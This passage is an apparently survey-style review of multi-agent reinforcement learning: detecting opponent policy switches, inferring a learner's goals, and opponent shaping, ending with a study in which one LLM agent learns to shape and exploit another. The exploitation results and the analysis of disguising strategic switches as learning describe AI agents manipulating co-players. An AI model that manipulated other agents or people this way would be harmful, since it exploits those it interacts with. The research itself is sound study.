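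Hernandez-Leal and colleagues built drift exploration into a new algorithm, R-max#, and proved that it detects switches within a limited number of observations. They also warn that some exploratory moves can provoke the opponent into switching. Their setting has a single opponent that is "not a learning agent", so the proof doesn't cover an opponent whose policy changes because of what the agent tried.

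DriftER checks the model's predictions instead of building a second model. *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) presents the method. In every round, the agent predicts what will happen next and records whether it was right, then uses this record to calculate a 95% confidence interval for its error rate. If the upper end of the interval rises $n$ times in a row, the agent starts learning again. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues state that DriftER detects a switch with probability $1-\delta$ if $n$ is on the order of $\log\delta/\log\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the highest rate at which the opponent explores or makes mistakes. This result also requires the opponent to keep to one strategy while the agent is learning.

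A wrong prediction always raises the upper end of the interval and a correct one always lowers it, so the rule amounts to waiting for $n$ wrong predictions in a row. If the opponent strays from its strategy in 5% of rounds, the chance that any three given predictions are all wrong is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. False alarms are therefore rare, but the agent can be slow to notice a real switch. Suppose the agent always predicts cooperation from a partner that used to defect in 5% of rounds. If the partner starts defecting in half of all rounds, three wrong predictions in a row take 14 rounds to appear on average. If it starts defecting in 15%, they take about 350. A CUSUM detector designed for that smaller change would need about 200 rounds, with at most one false alarm in a million.

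In the published example, the opponent switches strategy at round 750. After the switch, the error rate of an agent without a detector stays high, while DriftER relearns and its error rate falls again. *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017), a longer article, reports in its abstract that DriftER outperformed rival methods in the prisoner's dilemma and in Power TAC, a simulated electricity market.

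### A library of known opponents

MDP-CL and DriftER forget an opponent's old strategy when they detect a new one. Bayesian policy reuse, or BPR, keeps a library of known strategies with a prepared response to each. It also stores the rewards that each response tends to earn against each strategy. After every interaction, it updates its belief about which strategy it is facing:

$$\beta_t(\tau) = \frac{P(\sigma_t \mid \tau, \pi_t)\,\beta_{t-1}(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\sigma_t \mid \tau', \pi_t)\,\beta_{t-1}(\tau')}$$

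Here $\beta_t(\tau)$ is the probability that the opponent is using strategy $\tau$, $\pi_t$ is the response the agent used, and $\sigma_t$ is the reward it received.

BPR was a method for single agents facing unfamiliar tasks. In *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (2016), Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues adapted it for use against opponents. Their version, BPR+, never lets the probability of a known strategy fall to zero, so the agent can still recognise a strategy it had all but ruled out. It also uses drift exploration and can add new strategies to the library.

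BPR+ was tested in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The opponent used two of three strategies (tit-for-tat, Bully and Pavlov) and switched from one to the other halfway through 100 rounds. BPR+ was given all three strategies but not the time of the switch. When the opponent switched from tit-for-tat to Bully, BPR+ adapted within 3 rounds, while a version of MDP-CL that was also given the three strategies took more than 30. The table gives average payoffs per round.

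| Opponent's switch | Immediate best response | BPR+ | BPR+ without drift exploration | MDP-CL with known strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat to Bully | 2.0 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.65 |
| Bully to tit-for-tat | 2.0 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| Pavlov to tit-for-tat | 3.0 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.81 |
| Average of all six switches | 2.33 | 2.23 | 2.15 | 2.00 |

A switch to constant defection is easy to detect because it immediately lowers the agent's payoff. Drift exploration slightly reduces the payoff in that case. The agent can't detect a switch from constant defection to tit-for-tat unless it risks cooperating. Each attempt loses it 1 point against Bully, but if the opponent has changed, restoring cooperation gains it 2 points in every later round. An agent that retaliated by mistake faces the same choice, because as long as it keeps defecting, it can't discover that its partner is willing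 to cooperate.

BPR+ detects an unknown strategy by checking how probable its recent rewards were under each known one. If the average probability over the last 7 rounds is below 0.8 for every strategy in its library, it starts learning a new model. In one test, the library contained tit-for-tat and Pavlov but not Bully. The opponent switched to Bully at round 100, and BPR+ had learned a response by about round 160. When the opponent returned to Bully at round 300 after using another strategy, BPR+ needed only about 3 rounds to respond.

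The advantage was smaller when BPR+ started with an empty library. Over 2,000 rounds against an opponent that picked a new strategy at random every 200 rounds, it averaged 2.17 points, compared with 2.11 for MDP-CL with known strategies and 2.32 for an immediate best response.

### Opponents that reason about the agent

Later work used the library in larger games. *Towards a fast detection of opponents in repeated stochastic games* (Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, 2017) applied the same kind of belief to games with several states. In 2018, Zheng and colleagues introduced Deep BPR+, which uses neural networks. It takes into account the opponent's behaviour as well as the agent's rewards, and learns about a new strategy faster by reusing what it learned about similar ones.

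These methods all treat the opponent's switches as unrelated to what the agent does. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) considers an opponent that runs BPR itself and so changes policy in response to the agent. Their algorithm, Bayes-ToMoP, keeps two sets of beliefs, one about the opponent's strategy and one about what the opponent believes the agent will do. It uses the second set to predict the opponent's next policy, then combines this prediction with the first set, giving the prediction more weight when the agent's win rate rises and less when it falls.

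They tested it against three opponents in a simple soccer game on a 7 × 7 grid, in which each opponent had six policies for approaching the goal. The first switched at random between fixed policies and kept each for 200 episodes. The second ran BPR, and the third alternated between these two behaviours.

| Agent | Win rate against random switching | Against BPR | Against both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
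| BPR | 99.4% | 49.8% | 66.3% |
| Deep BPR+ | 99.5% | 71.6% | 78.9% |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 98.2% | 99.8% | 98.5% |

Bayes-ToMoP loses about one percentage point against the simple opponent but gains far more against the one that reasons. It succeeds by reasoning one step further than the opponent. When two Bayes-ToMoP agents play each other, neither has that advantage, and they do no better than two BPR agents. The paper also proves that Bayes-ToMoP will eventually identify any strategy in its library, but the proof assumes that the opponent keeps using that strategy and doesn't establish how long identification will take.

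### Watching actions instead of rewards

Rewards are a poor signal when they are rare. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024) designed a method for this case in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*. Their algorithm, OPS-DeMo, looks only at the opponent's situation and actions. It works as follows:

1. Start with a library of possible policies and a trained response to each. Set a running error of zero for every policy and guess which one the opponent is using.
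2. After each action, calculate how surprising it was under every policy in the library. The surprise is 1 minus the probability that the policy gave to that action.
3. Add the surprise to the policy's running error and subtract an allowance for normal randomness.
4. If a running error is below zero, set it to zero. If it is above the threshold, set it to the threshold.
5. If the error of the currently assumed policy has reached the threshold, declare a switch. Adopt the policy with the lowest running error and halve that error.
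6. Play the response to the assumed policy and return to step 2.

The allowance is

$$d = \alpha \sum_j p_j(1-p_j) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $p_j$ is the policy's probability of choosing action $j$ and $n$ is the number of actions. The sum is the average surprise if the opponent really is following the policy, and $(n-1)/n$ is the average if it acts at random. The strictness factor $\alpha$ determines how close the allowance is to the first of these.

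If a partner should cooperate in 95% of rounds and $\alpha$ is 0.9, each cooperative move lowers the running error by 0.09 and each defection raises it by 0.81. The error therefore tends to rise only if the partner defects in more than 9.5% of rounds. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.99 lowers this limit to about 5.5%, which makes the agent more sensitive to small changes but also more likely to raise false alarms.

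The method can't test a policy that chooses every action with equal probability, because each action's surprise then equals the allowance and the running error never changes. If the library contains one model that cooperates in 95% of rounds and another that acts at random, the agent will adopt the random model at its first alarm and never abandon it, even if the partner goes back to cooperating. Mridul and colleagues leave detecting such policies to future work.

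The experiment used a cooperative task in which two predators on a 10 × 10 grid had to catch two prey within 40 steps, and earned 100 points for catching both. Predator B chased one prey for 100 steps and then switched to the other, while Predator A had to work out which one to chase. Over 25 runs of 1,000 episodes each, Predator A averaged 90 points with OPS-DeMo and 60 without it. Predator A identified B's policy more accurately at higher values of $\alpha$.

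The comparison was easy for OPS-DeMo, which had both of B's policies in its library from the start. The agent that averaged 60 points had trained with a partner that switched policies, but it saw only the current state of the grid, so it couldn't use B's recent moves. The experiment didn't include BPR+ or Deep BPR+.

### Opponents that switch often

An agent benefits from detecting a switch only if enough time passes before the next one. If the opponent switches every 50 rounds and the agent takes 3 rounds to recognise each change, the agent has the wrong model of its opponent 6% of the time. If it takes 30 rounds, it has the wrong model 60% of the time.

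Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) observed this problem in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, which studies two games where cooperation is a pattern of behaviour rather than a single move. In Fruit Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits briefly remove a player from the game, so a cooperative player rarely fires. In Apple-Pear, each player prefers a different fruit, and a cooperative player leaves the other's favourite alone. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate how cooperative a player is from a sequence of game states. Their agent responds with slightly more cooperation than it has detected.

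The opponent alternated between a cooperative policy and a defecting one. It switched every 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 100 to 500 in Fruit Gathering, depending on the test. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two players together earned more than if the agent had always defected. Wang and colleagues found that detection became less accurate when the opponent switched more often, but they give no accuracy rates. The agent needs several episodes to notice a change, so the opponent may switch again before the agent has adjusted.

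When two of these agents played each other, they reached full cooperation even if both started by defecting, because each answered with a little more cooperation than it saw from the other.

A newer detector shows how much these methods can depend on their settings. In one of the two tests in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the experimenters changed the colours that the speaker and the listener used to identify their target. The detector took 262 episodes on average to detect this, after about eight early alarms. It calculates a moving average of the rewards from the last 8 episodes and tracks how much that average varies. Averaging over 10 episodes raised the delay to 1,100, while averaging over 5 raised it to 674 and more than doubled the early alarms. Another parameter sets how much weight the detector gives to the latest change. Reducing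 it from 0.67 to 0.5 cut the delay to 142 episodes but produced 44 early alarms. The detector missed the change in all three runs when the parameter was raised to 1, which should have made it more responsive.

### What happens when the opponent drifts

In these experiments, the opponent jumps between a few policies. Some learners behave this way, including a Q-learner that always takes its higher-rated action. But others change their probabilities gradually, and methods designed to detect jumps can produce several kinds of error when applied to them.

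Suppose a partner initially answers cooperation with cooperation 95% of the time, and this rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point each round. If MDP-CL builds a model every 100 rounds and reacts to a difference of 15 points, it will report a switch about every 300 rounds. After each alarm it plays at random for 100 rounds, so for about a third of the game it defects half the time. A partner that retaliates will defect in response, and one that is still learning may learn to stop cooperating.

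BPR+ may fill its library with outdated versions of the partner's strategy. In its own experiment, it needed about 60 rounds to detect and learn an unknown strategy, and this partner's cooperation rate would fall by 6 percentage points in that time. If the library already covers the range of the partner's behaviour, the drift can look like a single switch instead. With one entry for a partner that cooperates 95% of the time and another for 50%, the evidence begins to favour the second only after about 170 rounds, as it did with CUSUM.

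OPS-DeMo chooses from a fixed library of partner models, and all of them can be wrong. Suppose the library contains one model of a partner that cooperates in 95% of rounds and another of a partner that defects in 95%. If the real partner settles at 60% cooperation, the running errors of both models rise to the threshold. Halving one of these errors only delays the next alarm.

Other methods may not detect a change. DriftER can go hundreds of rounds without detecting that a partner's defections have tripled. Bayes-ToMoP checks for an unknown strategy only when its win rate falls below a threshold (70% in the experiments), so an opponent can gradually reduce the win rate from 99% to 75% without triggering this check. The 2026 detector is designed to respond to sudden changes in average reward. If the average falls by the same amount every episode, the signal it monitors stays constant.

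The tests also favoured methods designed for sudden switches. WoLF-PHC, a variant of Q-learning intended for opponents that change slowly, averaged 1.60 points in the six-switch experiment, while BPR+ averaged 2.23. The ranking might be different against an opponent that changes gradually.

The graded estimate in Wang and colleagues' study is better suited to gradual change because it doesn't assign the partner to one of a few types. In Fruit Gathering, their agent moves its estimate 2% of the way towards each new reading, so the estimate lags a steady drift by about 50 steps. If the partner's cooperation fell by a tenth of a point per step, the estimate would be about 5 points too high. The agent would reduce its own cooperation gradually, without having to decide that its partner had switched.

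## Telling exploration, gradual learning and deliberate switching apart

An agent can adjust to a change in its partner's behaviour without knowing the cause, but it needs to know the cause to predict what the partner will do next. Exploration usually fades as the partner gains experience. Gradual learning continues in whichever direction brings the partner the most reward, so the agent can redirect it by changing those rewards. A partner that has deliberately switched to gain an advantage will keep its new strategy until the advantage disappears.

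Each cause should leave its own pattern in the record:

| | Exploration | Learning drift | Strategic switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A round or two at a time | Builds up over many rounds | Lasts from the switch onwards |
| Link to payoffs | Unrelated to recent payoffs | Follows the payoffs received so far | Aims at payoffs still to come |
| Timing | Random, often rarer over time | After actions that paid well | When there is most to gain or least risk |

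These patterns overlap. The simple Q-learner from the first section learns gradually, but its move to defection looks like a strategic switch. The only clue to the difference is that the change comes right after a defection that earned 5 points. Exploration can also depend on payoffs. Under Shah and Marden's rule, players are more likely to choose at random after low payoffs.

### Three explanations of twelve moves

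Suppose that an agent cooperates for twelve rounds while its partner defects in rounds 5, 8, 10, 11 and 12 and cooperates in the rest. The agent considers three explanations:

- **Fixed plus noise:** the partner defects at random in 5% of rounds, as it did in a long earlier record.
- **Learner:** the partner starts with a 5% chance of defecting, and each defection that earns 5 points raises this by 15 percentage points, up to 95%.
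- **Switcher:** the partner defects in 5% of rounds until it switches, and in 95% afterwards. The switch is equally likely to come in any of the twelve rounds.

The likelihood of an explanation is the probability it gives to the moves that the partner actually made.

| Explanation | Likelihood of the first 8 moves | Likelihood of all 12 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plus noise | 1 in 540 | 1 in 4.6 million |
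| Learner | 1 in 190 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Switcher | 1 in 260 | 1 in 3,600 |

After eight rounds, the agent can't rule out any of the three explanations. Four rounds later, the fixed explanation is more than 1,000 times less likely than either of the others, but the learner is only 1.4 times as likely as the switcher. If the agent keeps cooperating, one more defection takes the learner to its 95% limit. From then on, the learner and switcher explanations predict the same thing in every round, so watching longer won't help the agent tell them apart.

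Without the earlier record, the agent might consider every fixed defection rate equally likely. The twelve moves would then have a likelihood of about 1 in 10,000 under a fixed policy, only four times lower than under the learner.

### Checking whether any explanation fits

A comparison like this always ranks one explanation best, even if every explanation on the list is wrong. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) presents a test of whether a hypothesis about a co-player is good enough, without comparing it to others. The hypothesis can use the whole history of play, so it can describe either a learner or a fixed policy.

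In every round, the agent draws a move from its hypothesis and sets it beside the co-player's real move. It then scores both sequences. One of their scores divides the probability of the chosen action by that of the most likely action. If the hypothesis is 95% cooperation, cooperating scores 1 and defecting scores about 0.05. The test asks how often the hypothesis would produce a gap in scores as large as the one observed:

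$$p = P\left(|T(\tilde{a}, \hat{a})| \geq |T(a, \hat{a})|\right)$$

Here $a$ is the co-player's real sequence of moves, $\hat{a}$ and $\tilde{a}$ are sequences drawn from the hypothesis, and $T$ is the difference between two sequences' scores, averaged over the interaction so far. The agent estimates $p$ from further simulated sequences, usually 50, and rejects the hypothesis if $p$ is below 0.01.

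Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on players who ignored the other player and whose action probabilities varied at random from round to round. Over 10,000 rounds, it was nearly always right with most choices of score. It failed to reject wrong hypotheses when the score used only the overall frequency of each action, because these players all have similar frequencies in the long run.

The results were worse for players that adapted to each other in 78 two-action games. The test generally accepted correct hypotheses, but it often failed to reject wrong ones. A wrong hypothesis may differ from the truth only in how the co-player would respond to moves that the agent never makes. When the agent played at random, the test rejected many more wrong hypotheses, though it still failed to reject many when the co-players were neural networks.

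An agent that doesn't test its list of possible co-players may not notice that the list is wrong. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) describes agents with a wrong list that get stuck in an endless cycle while still believing that they are choosing the right actions.

### Recovering a learner's goals

An agent that suspects drift can try to work out what the learner is drifting towards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a player's goals from its behaviour, but usually assumes that the player already acts almost optimally. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assumed instead that the player is a learner whose policy improves over time. In some of their tests, an observer trained on the inferred goals outperformed the learner it had watched.

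Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, allowed for learners that sometimes get worse. They assume that each update moves the policy in the direction that most increases expected reward:

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \alpha_t \nabla_\theta \psi_t\, \omega$$

The left side is the change in the policy's parameters, and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. The vector $\psi_t$ contains the expected totals of the things the learner might care about, and $\nabla_\theta \psi_t$ describes how those totals change with small changes in the policy. The observer uses least squares to find the weights $\omega$ that best explain the observed changes.

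In the prisoner's dilemma, comparing how fast a learner drifts towards defection when its partner cooperates and when its partner defects can separate greed from spite. Suppose the learner considers only the current round and may care about its own points, its partner's points, or both. If the partner cooperates, the learner gains 2 points by defecting and the partner loses 3. If the partner defects, the learner gains 1 point by defecting and the partner loses 4. A purely selfish learner drifts towards defection twice as fast when its partner cooperates as when its partner defects. A learner that only wants to hurt its partner drifts faster when its partner defects. However, a partner that has always cooperated can't tell greed from spite, because it hasn't seen how fast the learner drifts when it defects.

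Ramponi and colleagues tested their method, LOGEL, in a grid with five kinds of area, each with its own reward. It recovered the rewards of four kinds of learner, including a Q-learner that doesn't follow the update rule LOGEL assumes. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on one of the four and needed more learning steps on two others. LOGEL also found useful rewards in two simulated robot tasks, though in one of them an agent trained on the recovered reward learned more slowly.

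The method needs a batch of behaviour from each version of the policy. In the robot tasks, the learner ran 16 copies in parallel at each learning step, with trajectories of 2,000 moves, but a partner in a repeated game may make only one move between updates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only the observed situations and actions, but assumes the observer knows the learner's update rule and step size. *Multiagent Learning from Learners* extends Jacq and colleagues' approach to games in which every player is learning, and uses the recovered rewards to predict the other players' next updates.

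How much an observer can recover of a learner's preferences depends on how the learner makes mistakes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that an observer can in general recover only the preferred action from a no-regret learner. For example, a learner that always cooperates has no regret whether it prefers cooperation to defection slightly or strongly, so the observer can't tell how large a temptation would make it defect.

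A Boltzmann learner reveals more because it chooses worse actions less often the worse it believes them to be. Once its estimates have settled, the gap between its rewards for cooperating and defecting is approximately

$$R(C) - R(D) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{N(C)}{N(D)}$$

where $N$ counts how often it has chosen each action and $\beta$ measures how consistently it picks the better one. A learner that cooperates in 95% of rounds has a gap of 2.9 points if $\beta$ is 1, but only 1.5 points if $\beta$ is 2, so the observer has to know $\beta$. The occasional defections that might provoke retaliation are also the evidence of how much the learner values cooperation.

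These results are purely theoretical and assume that the reward for each action in each situation stays fixed. In a repeated game, that assumption holds only while the observer keeps its own policy unchanged.

### Inferring values from low regret

Another approach makes no assumption about the learning rule, only about how well it works. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, used it to estimate how much advertisers valued clicks on their search advertisements. They assumed that no single fixed bid would have earned an advertiser much more than its actual bids did. For every alternative bid $b'$, this means

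$$v\,\Delta P(b') \leq \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon$$

where $v$ is the value of a click, $\Delta P$ is the change in clicks from using $b'$ throughout, $\Delta C$ is the change in cost, and $\varepsilon$ is the regret allowed.

Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 10 more clicks a day for \$12 more, and a lower bid would have lost 10 clicks and saved \$8. With no regret, a click must be worth between \$0.80 and \$1.20 to the advertiser. Allowing \$1 of regret a day widens the range to \$0.70 to \$1.30. To get a single estimate, the researchers chose the value that required the least regret in proportion to earnings. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) uses a similar calculation, trying every value from 1 to 60 and keeping the one with the lowest regret.

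Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine Bing advertising accounts that changed their bids often. In each account, the bids on about 30% of the listings fit a constant value per click with almost no regret. The rest earned up to 40% less than the best fixed bid would have. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the advertisers were still learning how to bid for those listings. In one example, a listing with rising bids had higher regret than one with stable bids.

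The regret calculation assumes that a click's value stays the same all week, so an advertiser whose goals changed on Wednesday could also have high regret and look like one that was slow to learn. Low regret is more informative because it means that one unchanging goal can explain all the bids, even if the bids changed a great deal.

### Changes that depend on the agent

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, predict a co-player's next strategy without identifying its goals. Their method, LILI, represents the co-player's strategy as a short list of numbers, $z$, that stays constant during an encounter and may change before the next:

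$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i)$$

Here $\tau^i$ is what the agent did and experienced in encounter $i$. The agent never observes $z$. It trains one neural network to guess the next $z$ from its last encounter, and another to predict from that guess what will happen in the next encounter.

They tested LILI on a robot that defended a goal in air hockey. The opposing robot always aimed away from where the defender had last blocked. LILI blocked 91% of the final 100 shots, while a standard learning algorithm with no model of the opponent's strategy blocked 44%. Against one human expert who followed the same rule, a simpler version of LILI blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 for the standard algorithm. The full version relied on blocking with the edges of its paddle and was too fragile for human opponents.

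An agent could use the same idea to diagnose a change by checking whether its own past behaviour helps to predict the co-player's next strategy. If it does, the co-player is responding to the agent, which a co-player exploring at random would not do. But a co-player that switches deliberately also responds, so this check doesn't distinguish learning from a deliberate switch. Xie and colleagues warn that their assumption of a predictable strategy may fail when the co-player is itself a reinforcement learner.

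### Probing and what it costs

An agent can get better evidence by controlling its own behaviour, and the mildest way to do this is to keep its policy fixed. If the partner is exploring, its deviations will stay isolated. If the partner is drifting, its policy will keep changing until it has adapted to the agent's, and then stop. If the partner has switched, the change is already complete. This test works only if the agent starts it before the drift is over, and it can lose the agent points. An agent that keeps cooperating with a partner that defects in 95% of rounds scores about 1 point less per round than it would by defecting.

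A stronger probe changes the partner's payoffs. In the example of the twelve moves, this can distinguish a learner from a switcher within five rounds, which continued cooperation would never do. Suppose the agent defects from round 13 onwards, and a learner's chance of defecting falls by 15 percentage points each time a defection earns it only 1 point. If the partner defects in all of the next five rounds, it becomes about 30 times as likely to be a switcher as a learner. If it instead cooperates in the third and fifth of those rounds, it becomes about 55 times as likely to be a learner as a switcher.

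The probe does the most harm when the partner is innocent. Against a constant defector, the agent gains 1 point a round by defecting. Against a tit-for-tat player that had only been exploring, the agent would lose 9 points from its five defections and the retaliation that follows. The probe can also cause the behaviour it is meant to detect. Retaliation can teach some learners to stop cooperating, as in the earlier example with tit-for-tat, and the agent would then conclude that the learner had been hostile all along.

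A strategic opponent can imitate a learner by defecting gradually. After its first defection, the learner in the example takes about 13 rounds on average to reach its 95% limit and defects five more times on the way. A switcher would have defected about 12 times in those rounds. At 2 extra points per defection, the switcher gives up about 14 points by imitating the learner, which it can recover in seven or eight rounds of open exploitation.

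To keep up the disguise during a probe, the opponent would also have to return to cooperation when defection stopped benefiting it. As long as the opponent does this, the agent can influence it with the same incentives that would work on a real learner. The agent is in danger when the opponent no longer needs the disguise, for example because the relationship is about to end.

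## Simulated agents that treat the other player as a learner

Even if an agent can't tell why its partner changed, it can expect change from the start. An opponent-aware learner assumes that its co-player is also updating its policy, and accounts for this in its own updates. Most such agents also attempt opponent shaping, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines as acting to manipulate how the co-player learns, and so how it behaves afterwards.

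### One extra term in the learning rule

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the approach, known as LOLA. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the numbers that determine the two players' policies, and let $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ be player 1's expected total payoff. A naive learner moves its own numbers in the direction that most increases its payoff, and treats the co-player's numbers as constants:

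$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

Here $\delta$ is the step size. A LOLA learner instead considers its payoff after the co-player's next update. It assumes that the co-player is a naive learner with step size $\eta$, so that update is

$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

If the update is small, player 1's payoff afterwards is approximately

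$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

What the co-player learns depends on how player 1 behaves, so $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$. Taking this into account when differentiating gives the LOLA rule:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\, \left(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

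The correction at the end multiplies two things: how much player 1 gains from a change in the co-player's policy, and how much player 1 can redirect the co-player's learning by changing its own. (The full derivative has one more term, which Foerster and colleagues leave out.)

A small example shows why this can favour reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability $p$ after its co-player cooperates and with probability $q$ after it defects. The co-player cooperates in a share $x$ of rounds, whatever player 1 does. All three start at 1/2, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and $V$ is the average payoff per round. With $\eta = 0.1$, the two parts of the rule push player 1 in these directions:

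| | Push on $p$ | Push on $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Naive gradient | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| LOLA's correction | +1.05 | −1.40 |
| Total | +0.30 | −2.15 |

Player 1 always scores less in the current round by cooperating, so the naive gradient lowers both probabilities and leads to constant defection. The correction raises $p$ and lowers $q$, which moves player 1 towards tit-for-tat. Player 1 gains a lot when the co-player cooperates more, and the co-player will learn to do so only if it scores more by cooperating than by defecting. The co-player's gradient points towards defection at the start, but towards cooperation once player 1 plays tit-for-tat.

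An agent that predicted the co-player's next update but treated it as fixed would still lower both $p$ and $q$, because it would ignore how its own policy affects that update. In this example, $p$ also falls if $\eta$ is below about 0.07, because the correction is then too weak to outweigh the naive gradient.

### LOLA's early results

LOLA's results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use them as a reference point for later methods. Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, with each player getting −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA learners played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81% and averaged −1.06. Pairs of naive learners did so with a probability of 21% and averaged −1.98. When the LOLA learners had to estimate their gradients from play, they averaged −1.17.

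In a separate test, a LOLA learner averaged −1.28 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners, who averaged −1.99 each, but the LOLA learner gained more. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.04 each, so both players had a reason to adopt LOLA.

LOLA also worked in the Coin Game, where two agents, one red and one blue, move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for every coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA learners collected were their own colour, falling to about 60% when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its moves.

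### Successors to LOLA

LOLA needs the co-player's policy and payoffs, or a good estimate of them. It assumes that the co-player learns naively, and it looks only one update ahead. Its correction depends on second derivatives, which are hard to estimate from noisy play. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 games in their experiments with estimated gradients.

LOLA assumes a naive co-player, which is false whenever two LOLA learners meet. Each expects to influence the other without being influenced in return. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and illustrates it with the tandem game. Player 1 picks a number $x$ and has a loss of $(x+y)^2 - 2x$, and player 2 picks $y$ and has a loss of $(x+y)^2 - 2y$. Each wants its own number to be high, but both losses rise if the sum is too large. Naive learners settle where the numbers add up to 1, with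 a combined loss of 0. Two LOLA learners with $\eta = 0.1$ settle at a sum of 1.25 and a combined loss of about 0.6, because each raises its number expecting the other to lower its own.

A LOLA learner could assume that its co-player also uses LOLA, and so on to higher levels, but this reasoning may never settle. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, the predicted updates roughly double with every level. Willi and colleagues instead train two neural networks, $f_1$ and $f_2$, to produce updates that are correct predictions of each other:

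$$f_1 = \alpha \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = \alpha \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1 + f_1, \theta^2)$$

When both players used a high step size $\alpha$, Willi and colleagues' method, COLA, learned a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and earned close to the best possible total. At a low step size, COLA and every method they compared with it ended in mutual defection. The researchers also proved that mutually correct predictions can still drive players away from stable outcomes, so the false assumption about the co-player can't be the only cause of the arrogance.

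Other methods look further ahead, such as Meta-MAPG, from *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). During training, both players update several times in a row, and Meta-MAPG then adjusts the agent's starting policy to raise the agent's payoff over the whole chain of updates. In deployment, the agent starts with that policy and keeps learning.

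*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) presents M-FOS, which treats the learning process as a larger game. Each step of this larger game is a full episode of the original game, the agent's move is its policy for the next episode, and its reward is that policy's score in the episode. The agent can use ordinary reinforcement learning to learn how its policies affect the co-player over many updates. It needs no second derivatives and no assumption about how the co-player learns.

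M-FOS exploited naive learners far more than LOLA did. In the prisoner's dilemma, its published average score was −0.51, against −2.14 for the naive learner, which would have done better under constant mutual defection. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce these averages in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* and came close in two runs. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS begins with tit-for-tat to build up cooperation.

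In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues published learning-aware policy gradients, or COALA-PG, which also avoid modelling the co-player's learning rule. The agent is a sequence model that chooses its actions based on its own history over many matches. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method because its code wasn't public. Their version reproduced the published experiment on shaping naive learners, but not the one with a mixed group of co-players.

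### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can shape another. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from 2024, and made each move by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D".

The naive learner saw the rules and the last pair of moves, and updated its policy by reinforcement learning after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a running count of each pair of moves in the current trial of five episodes. It updated its own policy only at the end of the trial, to maximise its total reward over all five episodes, so it could learn how its behaviour in one episode affected the co-player's policy in the next. After training, each pair of agents played 100 games. The table gives average payoffs per round.

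| Game | Two naive learners (each) | Shaper | Its naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (4, 3, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

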